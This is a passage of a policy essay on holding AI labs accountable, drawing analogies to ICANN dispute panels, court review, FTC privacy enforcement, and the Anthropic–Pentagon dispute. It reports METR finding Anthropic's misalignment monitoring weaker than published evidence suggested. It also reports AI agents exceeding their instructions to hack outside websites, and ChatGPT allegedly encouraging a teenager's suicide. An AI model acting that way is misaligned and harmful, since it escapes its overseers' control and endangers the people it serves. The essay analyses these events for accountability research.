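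The process can also be slow. Bekele describes a case over .persiangulf that lasted eleven years and cost more than $274,000 in panel fees. It ended in January 2026 because the claimant company had ceased to exist in 2018 and nobody involved had noticed.

### METR reads Anthropic's risk report

Labs have no equivalent of ICANN's panels, but some let outside evaluators examine their safety claims. In August 2026 Anthropic published its latest *Risk Report*, a 186-page account of why it thought its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The part on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, rests on eight main claims. Two of them are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its safeguards would probably stop the harm if a model did misbehave. The report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which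 is no substitute for an outside review.

METR, the evaluation group, supplied an outside review on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could read passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, but could not search the company's records to check them. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication but did neither, and METR says it did not change any of its own conclusions.

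The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

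An outsider with only the public report could not have reached that last conclusion. It is also the most useful one for the future, because monitoring will matter more as models become more capable.

### Deeper access, with most of the evidence removed

Anthropic promised METR more access, much like an employee's, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and desks. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data or details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

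The first results came out on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

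METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. In October, when Anthropic could have blocked the whole review, it had removed nothing, probably because METR had seen much less that was worth hiding. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on METR's word.

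The deeper access exposed a difference between what Anthropic had written privately and publicly. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

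Anthropic's framework has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks those models may plausibly have crossed the threshold already. A panel reviewing ICANN could have ruled on such a question, but METR can only publish its opinion, and Anthropic still decides whether its models have crossed the threshold.

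Two critics doubt that such reviews can do much. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts lab employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. The ban on vetoes, announced a month later, answers part of this criticism. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement, and METR has a reason to protect access that few others have.

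Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries instead that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, so an auditor has no fixed standard to check against. ICANN's panels could compare the board's conduct with written bylaws, but METR often has to judge whether an argument is convincing, and other researchers can test that judgment only if they see the evidence. On this view, the heavy redactions in November were more serious than they would be in an ordinary audit.

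### What made review effective

Access to records made the clearest difference. METR's most important findings, about weak monitoring and the estimate just below two, came from material the public had not seen. But access alone is not enough. In Bekele's case, evidence of misconduct at ICANN led to no remedy.

Outside funding seems to matter less than whether the company can punish an unwelcome ruling by withdrawing its money. Meta pays for the Oversight Board, and platforms pay most of the cost of the European bodies, yet these bodies regularly rule against the companies that fund them. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November work, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It is still vulnerable because it depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw.

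Binding rulings matter most when compliance would be a heavy burden. ICANN followed an advisory ruling on .xxx, so a company that cares about its reputation may comply without being forced to. But when Meta received both an order and a recommendation in the same case, it followed only the order. Namecheap's experience shows that a binding ruling also has to cover what the claimant cares about. Under a safety framework, the outside reviewer would therefore decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the promised protections would follow automatically. If the reviewer could only send the question back to the lab, the lab could reconsider and reach the same answer, as ICANN did with .africa.

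A duty to answer is much easier to introduce, and answering voluntarily has already worked on a small scale. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic was not obliged to respond, but it prepared changes to the text, and METR published a second review that took the changes into account. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) warns against mistaking voluntary cooperation for accountability, which also requires standards and a way to judge conduct against them. The organisation runs self-regulation schemes, so it has an interest in the argument, but the distinction is sound.

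A lab could adopt Meta's 60-day deadline for responding to each recommendation from an outside reviewer. It would have to state publicly what it will change or why it refuses, and the reviewer could then say whether the response addresses the problem. If the details are dangerous, the lab could give its reasons in general terms. Sixty days is too long for the most serious findings, such as a crossed threshold, and the lab should have to respond to those before it trains or releases a more capable model.

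## Recognition by courts

A judge is an outside reviewer whom neither ICANN nor a lab appoints. When a private rule comes up in a lawsuit, the judge can give it several kinds of weight. A judge who defers accepts the private decider's conclusion unless something went badly wrong, such as bribery. A judge who enforces the rule as a contract ignores that conclusion and decides whether someone broke a rule they had agreed to. A judge can also treat the rule as evidence of what a company knew, or as a promise to the public that the company may not deceptively break.

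If a lab bans a user for running a fraud and the user sues, a deferential judge would ask only whether the lab decided honestly. A judge applying the usage policy as a contract would reexamine the facts. A victim of the fraud who sued the lab could cite the same policy to show that the lab knew people misused its model in this way.

### A clause that leaves both sides free to sue

The UDRP procedure does not stop either side from taking the dispute to a court for "independent resolution" before or after the case. WIPO had recommended this in 1999. According to Magee's *Domain Name Disputes* (2003), WIPO wanted either party to be able to have a court hear the dispute de novo, meaning from the beginning and without relying on the panel.

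The rules also determine where a holder must sue to stop a transfer. In its complaint, the trademark owner must choose either the location of the registrar's main office or the holder's registered address, and accept the authority of the courts there. A holder who loses has ten business days to file a lawsuit in those courts and send the registrar proof. A trademark owner who loses has no such deadline and can sue under trademark law or, if the panel allows it, file a second UDRP complaint.

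In a lawsuit after a UDRP case, the judge hears a claim under trademark law or some other law, and the result decides who keeps the domain name. The lawsuit is not really an appeal. Sorkin (2001), in *Judicial Review of ICANN Domain Name Dispute Decisions*, explains that a panel's decision has no formal legal status, so a court has nothing to confirm or overturn.

### What American judges made of panel decisions

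The early cases depended on whether a UDRP proceeding counts as arbitration. A federal statute allows American courts to set aside an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, such as corruption, evident partiality or an arbitrator's refusal to hear important evidence. An ordinary mistake about the law is usually not enough. If the statute had covered the UDRP, most domain holders who lost would have had little chance of overturning the decision in court.

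In the first case, *Weber-Stephen v. Armitage Hardware* (2000), a maker of barbecue grills filed a UDRP complaint against a retailer that had registered webergrills.com and similar names, and sued the retailer the next day. The federal court in Illinois held that the panel's decision would not bind it, relying mainly on the policy's text, which allows lawsuits to run alongside UDRP cases. The court paused the lawsuit until the panel ruled, and left open how much weight it would give the ruling.

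In *Parisi v. NetLearning* (2001), a federal court in Virginia held that the arbitration statute did not apply to a UDRP decision. Dan Parisi had registered netlearning.com more than a year before NetLearning first used its trademark, but he lost before a panel, with Sorkin dissenting. When he sued, NetLearning argued that his complaint gave no valid ground for setting aside an arbitration award. The court rejected this argument because trademark owners have no contract with the registrar and can skip the UDRP altogether, and because the policy leaves the wider dispute to the courts. Later in 2001, a Pennsylvania court cited *Parisi* as authority for deciding such disputes afresh.

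A federal appeals court then went further in *Sallen v. Corinthians Licenciamentos* (2001). Sallen, a Massachusetts resident, had lost corinthians.com before a UDRP panel to a company connected with the Brazilian football club Corinthians. The company argued that there was no dispute for a court to settle because it had no plans to sue him under the American cybersquatting statute, the ACPA. The court disagreed and held that the ACPA gives a holder who has lost before a panel a right to sue for the name's return, and that a court's reading of the statute overrides a panel's reading of the UDRP.

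*Dluhos v. Strasberg* (2003) concerned leestrasberg.com, a domain matching the name of a famous acting teacher. Eric Dluhos, who had no lawyer, sued instead of defending the UDRP case, and the panel ordered a transfer. The trial judge reviewed that order with the deference due to an arbitration award. The appeals court held that this was a mistake, because either side can go to court before, during or after a UDRP case, so the panel's decision is not final. It sent the case back for a fresh decision under the ACPA.

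*Barcelona.com v. Excelentísimo Ayuntamiento de Barcelona* (2003) shows that a court deciding a dispute afresh can reach the opposite result from a panel. A WIPO panel had transferred barcelona.com to the city council because the council had "better rights and more legitimate interests", a comparison that the UDRP's text does not call for. The trial court gave the panel's ruling no weight but reached the same result. The appeals court reversed the trial court, and the company kept the name. The appeals court held that the trial judge should have applied American trademark law instead of Spanish law, and that under American law nobody could claim the plain name of a city as a trademark without showing that the public linked it to a particular business.

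### The arguments for and against deference

Some scholars wanted courts to defer to panel decisions. Magee summarises Donna Howard's case for deference, which is that panelists are experts, work cheaply, decide within weeks and avoid the question of which country's courts should hear a dispute. If losers can always start again before a judge, some of that advantage disappears.

Sorkin replied that panels and courts answer different questions. A panel compares the text of a domain name with the text of a trademark, while a court deciding whether a name is likely to confuse people also considers what each side sells, how strong the trademark is and whether anyone has actually been confused. Panels also work quickly and on paper. Domain name holders cannot negotiate the contract that binds them, and this is one situation in which critics of arbitration want courts to look harder. Magee agreed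 and added that courts should not have to follow private decision-makers, however efficient.

Sorkin had an interest in the *Parisi* result because he was the dissenting panelist, but he was also arguing against the authority of his own UDRP decisions. His argument is persuasive for disputes with contested facts, but it matters less for a case such as hiring-anthropic.com, where a judge would almost certainly have agreed with the panel.

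### An English court declines to reopen a case

In *Yoyo.email v. Royal Bank of Scotland* (2015), a British company had registered several .email domains that matched the names of the bank and related brands. After a panel ordered the transfer of the domains, the company asked the High Court in London to declare that it had not acted in bad faith.

The court refused. It read the UDRP's clause as letting holders bring any claim national law already gives them, but not as creating a new claim or making the court an appeal body. English law has no equivalent of the right to sue that the American court found in the ACPA. The bank's counterclaims for trademark infringement and passing off (misleading the public into thinking that one business is connected with another) did have a basis in English law, and they succeeded. An earlier English case that Magee describes, *British Telecommunications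 v. One in a Million*, had treated registering famous company names for resale as passing off.

The English judge did not defer to the panel's conclusion, but a holder who cannot bring a claim is still left with the panel's decision. WIPO had wanted fresh review to be available to everyone, and a private policy could not guarantee that without support from national law. A trademark owner who can choose between courts in England and the United States therefore has a reason to choose England.

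Helfer (2004), in *Wither the UDRP*, described three ways the system might develop. It could become largely independent of national courts, follow American law and send challenges to American courts, or draw on many countries' laws. The evidence on court challenges from that period fits the American path. Magee counted 48 UDRP disputes that had gone to court, 47 of them apparently filed in the United States. The other was a Canadian case that a court agreed should be heard in Pennsylvania.

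### Why so few losers go to court

Few domain-name holders who lost before a panel went on to sue in American courts, even though those courts give panels no deference. Magee compared the 48 challenges with almost 4,500 UDRP cases, a rate of about 1 percent. The count came from a website that tracked such suits and probably missed some.

That rate includes many people who had no reason to sue. A fairer comparison leaves out holders who won and those who never answered the complaint. In the early studies, about 54 percent of cases were undefended, and complainants won about two-thirds of the rest. At those rates, roughly 1,400 holders would have fought and lost. Even if all 48 lawsuits came from this group, only 3 or 4 percent of these holders sued.

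It is harder to say how often courts reach a different result. WIPO publishes only a selection of court cases, which cannot give a reversal rate, and many suits settle. Of the five early federal cases that Sorkin describes, only one had clearly produced a different result by late 2001. In that case, *Referee Enterprises v. Planet Ref*, a magazine publisher that had lost before a panel persuaded a court to ban the domain holder, an online publisher, from using the word "referee" in any web address. The judge did not mention the panel's decision. In *Barcelona.com*, a later case, the court ruled for a domain holder that had lost before a panel.

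Cost explains the low rate of lawsuits better than losers' satisfaction with the UDRP does. A federal suit often costs about $100,000, so a holder would be foolish to sue over a name worth $10,000, even with a good chance of winning. The holder also has only two weeks to find a lawyer, possibly in another country, and risks a counterclaim for damages, which a UDRP panel can't award. Sorkin suggested both cost and the belief that a court would be hard to persuade as reasons for the shortage of lawsuits.

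Many losing holders also have no case. Someone who used a name for phishing will not sue to get it back, for reasons unrelated to satisfaction or legal fees. Holders with a good defence often win at the panel stage, so fewer of those who lose deserved to win. But the holders who sued Network Solutions in 1996 mostly got what they wanted before a hearing, so people with a business at stake do use the courts when they can afford to. The right to sue probably protects owners of valuable names quite well but other holders rather badly.

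The UDRP never needed judges to defer to its decisions, because registrars carry them out unless a party takes the dispute to court. A lab can likewise close an account on its own. It needs a court only for what it cannot do itself, such as collecting damages or controlling a model that someone has downloaded.

### Are AI labs' restrictions enforceable?

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that many restrictions in AI terms of use would be hard to enforce in court. A software licence normally rests on copyright. Copying the program without the owner's permission would be illegal, and the licence gives that permission on conditions. Someone who breaks the conditions may be infringing copyright, even if they got the program from a third party and never agreed to the licence.

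American copyright protects only what a human author created. Henderson and Lemley think neither a model's weights nor its answers are likely to qualify for much protection, because an automated training process produces the weights and the model produces the answers. A lab would then have to rely on contract, which binds only people who accepted it. If a user downloads an open-weight model and passes a copy to a friend, the friend may have no obligation to the lab.

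Contract claims can also fail, because federal copyright law can override a contract that tries to recreate copyright-like control over uncopyrightable material, though courts differ on how far this goes. Laws against hacking and breaking digital locks are a poor fit for a customer who logged in normally and then misused the answers. Henderson and Lemley expect clauses that forbid customers from building competing models to be the hardest to enforce. They only partly regret this, because such terms can also obstruct research and competition. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are harmful enough to prohibit.

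The argument is strongest for open weights. A lab that hosts its model can reasonably reply that it is selling a service and does not need copyright to set conditions on it. American courts have enforced standard online terms in other industries. One case involved LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn members' profiles. In 2022 a court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment. But that took more than five years of litigation, and hiQ was a business with a known address.

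A lab may rarely need to sue to stop a customer, since it can close the account, but closing the account doesn't make the customer pay for the harm. Contract damages generally compensate the lab for its own loss. If a customer uses a chatbot to defraud pensioners, the lab may have no loss that a court would measure, and the pensioners are not parties to the contract.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no model developer that had sued for money or an injunction over a breach of its terms. Companies have since begun to sue abusers. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get into its OpenAI image service and had sold others the means to make harmful pictures. A court let Microsoft seize a website central to the scheme, and Microsoft later named defendants in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft could bring claims under computer-crime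 law because of the theft, so the case is little help in judging whether a usage policy alone would be enough. xAI's suit against the Grok user accused of making sexualised deepfakes involves something closer to an ordinary breach of the rules.

Suits like these may deter people who can be found, but they will not give labs the kind of enforcement that registrars give trademark owners. A registrar can carry out a UDRP decision against an anonymous domain holder in any country, while Microsoft first had to work out who its defendants were.

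### Arbitration and changeable terms

Labs' terms may be more effective at keeping customers' claims out of court. Two law professors, John Newman and Andres Sawicki, reviewed 100 sets of terms for generative AI products. Some of these terms block users from going to court or make it too expensive, according to *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework*, Equitable Growth's summary of their working paper. Some cap what a user can recover, and some waive jury trials only for claims that users bring against the company.

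An arbitration clause, like the one in OpenAI's terms, is the usual way to keep a dispute out of court. Judges defer to arbitrators' decisions in a way that they refused to defer to UDRP panels. A domain holder who loses before a panel can ask an American judge to consider the dispute afresh, but a ChatGPT user who loses in arbitration generally cannot, unless there was corruption or a similar failure. Arbitrators also often give few reasons or none, and their awards are usually private, so later users cannot learn from them. Newman and Sawicki want courts to have the chance to set precedents on these questions before the terms settle them.

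Arbitration can help users because it can be cheaper than a lawsuit and the arbitrator comes from outside the company. But many terms of service combine arbitration with a ban on group claims, and few people will pursue a small sum on their own. The US Supreme Court upheld such a ban in a 2011 case about mobile phone contracts.

In Newman and Sawicki's sample, 96 percent of the terms let the company change them without the other side's consent, and 42 percent did not require meaningful notice of a change. In about 70 percent, users promised to pay if their use of the service led to a copyright claim against the company. A court might not enforce all of these provisions. In 2007 a federal appeals court held that a telephone company could not bind a customer to new terms, including an arbitration clause, just by posting them on its website. So a lab that wants a court to enforce a clause has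 a reason to tell users about it.

People who never accepted the terms, such as the victim of a deepfake, can sue the lab without going through its arbitration clause.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive in a San Francisco court. They alleged that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that it had encouraged their son and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI had rushed the model to market.

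In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that any harm resulted at least partly from Raine's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT. It pointed out that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and warned against relying on the model's answers as the only source of truth. Its rules also prohibited using the service for self-harm or getting around its safety measures. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, objected that OpenAI was blaming a teenager for using the chatbot in the way it was designed to work.

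OpenAI cited its terms as a defence and did not ask the court to enforce them against anyone. The defence has obvious weaknesses. Minors can usually get out of contracts. In California, a manufacturer generally can't escape liability for a defective product by pointing to misuse it should have foreseen, and OpenAI's written ban on discussing self-harm is fairly good evidence that it foresaw such discussions. But a jury might give OpenAI some credit for warnings the user ignored, and the family still has to prove that the chatbot's behaviour caused the death.

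No court appears to have decided yet whether the terms protect OpenAI, but the litigation around *Raine* has grown. Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) described seven new suits over psychological harm. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) puts the number of coordinated cases at 33, including one brought by the father of a 15-year-old in Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, published on 1 December 2026, still treats whether the law can hold the company responsible as an open question.

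A ruling for OpenAI on this point would give every lab a reason to write longer lists of forbidden uses, whether or not it enforced them. If the court treats OpenAI's list as proof that the company knew the danger, labs will have to show what they did to prevent the uses they forbade.

### How voluntary privacy policies became enforceable

In the late 1990s the United States had no general law on how websites could use personal data. Many sites published privacy policies anyway, partly to reassure customers and partly to persuade the government that it did not need to legislate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforced these policies under a much older law that bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

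It worked like this:

1. A company published a statement about what it would do with people's data.
2. The FTC found that the company had done something else.
3. It accused the company of deception, which requires a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their choices.
4. The company usually settled and accepted an order, often lasting 20 years, that required it to keep its word and sometimes to submit to outside audits.
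5. If it broke the order, the FTC could seek large fines.

The FTC brought the first internet privacy case in 1998, alleging that GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, had passed on members' information in ways it had said it would not. In 2002 the drug company Eli Lilly settled after an employee's email exposed the addresses of 669 people who had signed up for reminders related to the antidepressant Prozac. Lilly had not meant to break its promise of confidentiality, but the FTC argued that the promise implied taking reasonable care. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order.

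The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that the FTC's privacy settlements came to work much like case law. Companies' lawyers studied them to learn what the FTC would accept, although judges had reviewed very few. UDRP decisions gained influence similarly, through publication and repeated use.

The FTC also limited how a company could change its privacy policy. Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses under the name Hooked on Phonics, promised not to share customers' information, then rented it out and rewrote its policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC treated it as unfair to apply the new policy to information the company had collected under the old one, though the company could change its promise for future customers.

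The method punished companies for breaking their promises, so a company could reduce its risk by promising very little. Many privacy policies became long and vague, and a company with no policy at all was harder to accuse of deception.

### Whether the same thing has begun for AI

The FTC already uses this power against exaggerated claims about AI. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company paid $193,000. But DoNotPay's claim was about how well a product worked, which is different from a lab's promise to test for dangerous capabilities or to hold back a model that fails.

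The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating the leading labs' safety practices, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Several companies had disclosed that their AI agents went beyond their instructions and hacked outside websites. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies.

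The FTC may have asked about both safeguards and marketing materials to compare what the companies did with what they told the public. The privacy cases started with that kind of comparison. But the FTC can also act against unfair practices without a broken promise, and an investigation may end without any charges.

State attorneys general have gone further. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's deceptive practices law. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges that the company's "misrepresentations about ChatGPT" contributed to suicides, shootings and addiction among minors. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state also wants the court to find that the sale of ChatGPT is a public nuisance and that OpenAI breached a duty of care. Neither claim depends on a promise. On 14 October, eight more states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed coordinated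 but separate suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta.

In September Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after the filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. OpenAI had other reasons to pause, including hacking by its own agents, so the lawsuit may not have caused it.

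### What it would take to enforce a safety framework

Suppose a lab says in its framework that it tests every new model for help with biological weapons, then secretly skips the tests and releases the model. As in the privacy cases, the statement would have been false when customers bought access, but the FTC would still have to show that the statement mattered to them. A hospital or bank choosing a model might well care, while someone who wants help with homework has probably never heard of the framework. Now that Anthropic's shares are trading, shareholders can also sue if it misleads them about something important to the company's value, which could include its safety practices.

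Consumer-protection law is a reasonable tool against a lab that secretly breaches its framework, but the privacy cases offer much less help against one that openly weakens it. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was replacing its promise to pause, so anyone who signed up afterwards could have known. The Gateway rule protected people whose data the company already held, and a promise about training future models has no obvious equivalent. The FTC could also do little with Anthropic's statement that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

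The labs' newest promises may be easier to enforce because they are more concrete. On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* identifies it as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and set up board committees to read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*.

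Many early privacy policies were not enforceable by themselves either. If a company falsely told customers that it had an independent auditor, the FTC could call that deception regardless of the accord's own status. Whether the FTC would do so is partly a political question. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The FTC's chair also helps lead the administration's task force on advanced AI, which has taken a harder line since more safety incidents came out.

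### The nonprofits' suit of November 2026

Another lawsuit uses the labs' own statements in a different way. On 12 November, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

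California's law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. It lets a private plaintiff borrow a violation of some other law and sue over it as unfair competition. Bot Mutiny lists the practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- building AI that repeatedly improves itself
- trying to create AI that equals human intelligence or far exceeds it (superintelligence)
- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
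- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that the companies may be unable to control

The nonprofits mainly use the companies' warnings as evidence that the danger is real and that the companies know about it, rather than accusing them of breaking their promises. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. The complaint adds that "unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong" about the danger.

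The hacking claim looks the most conventional, because laws against breaking into computers already exist and the nonprofits can cite specific incidents. They would still have to show that a company is responsible for an agent that acted without instructions. It is much less clear which existing law a company breaks by trying to build superintelligence. Judges may also hesitate to halt an entire industry's research when legislatures have not done so.

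The plaintiffs must also show that the practices cost them money or property. In 2023, California's highest court made this easier for organisations by ruling that staff time spent responding to a harmful practice can count, unless it was spent on the lawsuit itself. Plaintiffs cannot collect damages under this law, but a judge can order a company to stop the practice. The nonprofits' suit could therefore matter more for safety than a large award in another case, though the nonprofits seem unlikely to win everything they ask for.

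If plaintiffs can use a lab's candid risk reports as evidence against it, the lab's lawyers will want the reports to be shorter and vaguer, as many privacy policies became. American evidence rules deal with a similar problem. Owners might put off repairs after an accident if plaintiffs could use the repairs to prove that the owners had been careless, so the rules generally prohibit that use. Nothing comparable protects a lab that publishes an honest estimate of its own risks.

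Labs can also get into legal trouble for restraint. In September 2026 a group of plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Courts applying competition law are suspicious of rivals who agree to limit what they sell, even for good reasons. A shared list of forbidden uses would probably be easier to defend than a shared pause, because it restricts misuse without holding back the product. But the threat of such suits gives each lab another reason to make its safety promises alone, and competition makes those promises the hardest to keep.

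## When the user is a government: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Most people who dislike a lab's usage policy can only accept it or not use the product. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had more options when it objected to two clauses in Anthropic's policy. In early 2026 it declared the company a national-security risk, and the president ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether this was legal.

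### Two clauses Anthropic would not drop

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute and separates undisputed facts from each side's claims. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million.

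The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and fire without a human decision.

That autumn the two sides began discussing a new deployment, and the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet run weapons reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans.

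The department denied wanting to do either thing. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, saying in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides therefore disagreed more about who should set the limits than about what the military planned to do.

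On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of military contracts, or Hegseth might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats conflicted, since one implied that Claude was too risky to use and the other that it was too important to do without.

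Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution" and announced the government-wide ban. Hegseth then ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal designations, under two statutes, followed in early March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the department's letter, the department's chief negotiator emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here".

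### A limit that Anthropic could not enforce

The court described the policy as "a purely contractual limit" in this setting. Anthropic supplied the model to the department or a main contractor, which tested it and ran it on its own systems. After that, Anthropic could not read the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitor in the government version recorded risk scores but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. If someone had used Claude for forbidden surveillance, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak.

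So the department could have signed the two clauses and broken them with little risk of discovery. It still fought hard to remove them, which suggests that written limits have some force even when the lab cannot check compliance. Military lawyers and contractors would have had to treat a forbidden use as a breach. Officials also worried about Anthropic interpreting the clauses during a war. They said an Anthropic executive had questioned, in a conversation with a software supplier, how the military had used Claude in an operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, and there is no evidence that anyone at the company tried to stop it.

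Claude's training sets a separate limit that doesn't depend on Anthropic's involvement, because the model can refuse a request on any computer it runs on. In 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The California judge treated this as a minor incident and focused on the contract, while the appeals court in Washington gave much more weight to the model's built-in restrictions.

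### The California ruling

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The designation before her court rested on a procurement statute that lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. Lin held that Congress had meant covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and that openly insisting on a contract term did not qualify.

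Hegseth had also failed to show Congress what milder measures the department had considered, although the statute requires it. An obvious alternative was simply to change suppliers, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. The four-page memo justifying the designation said the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department had given the company a Top Secret clearance and praised its work. By the time of the ruling, the government had stopped defending the memo's main technical claim, that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation.

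The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. That is hard to rule out, because the refusal and the publicity happened at the same time. But the breadth of the response supports Lin. A ban covering agencies with no military role does little to protect soldiers from a faulty model, and the government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted.

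### The D.C. Circuit ruling

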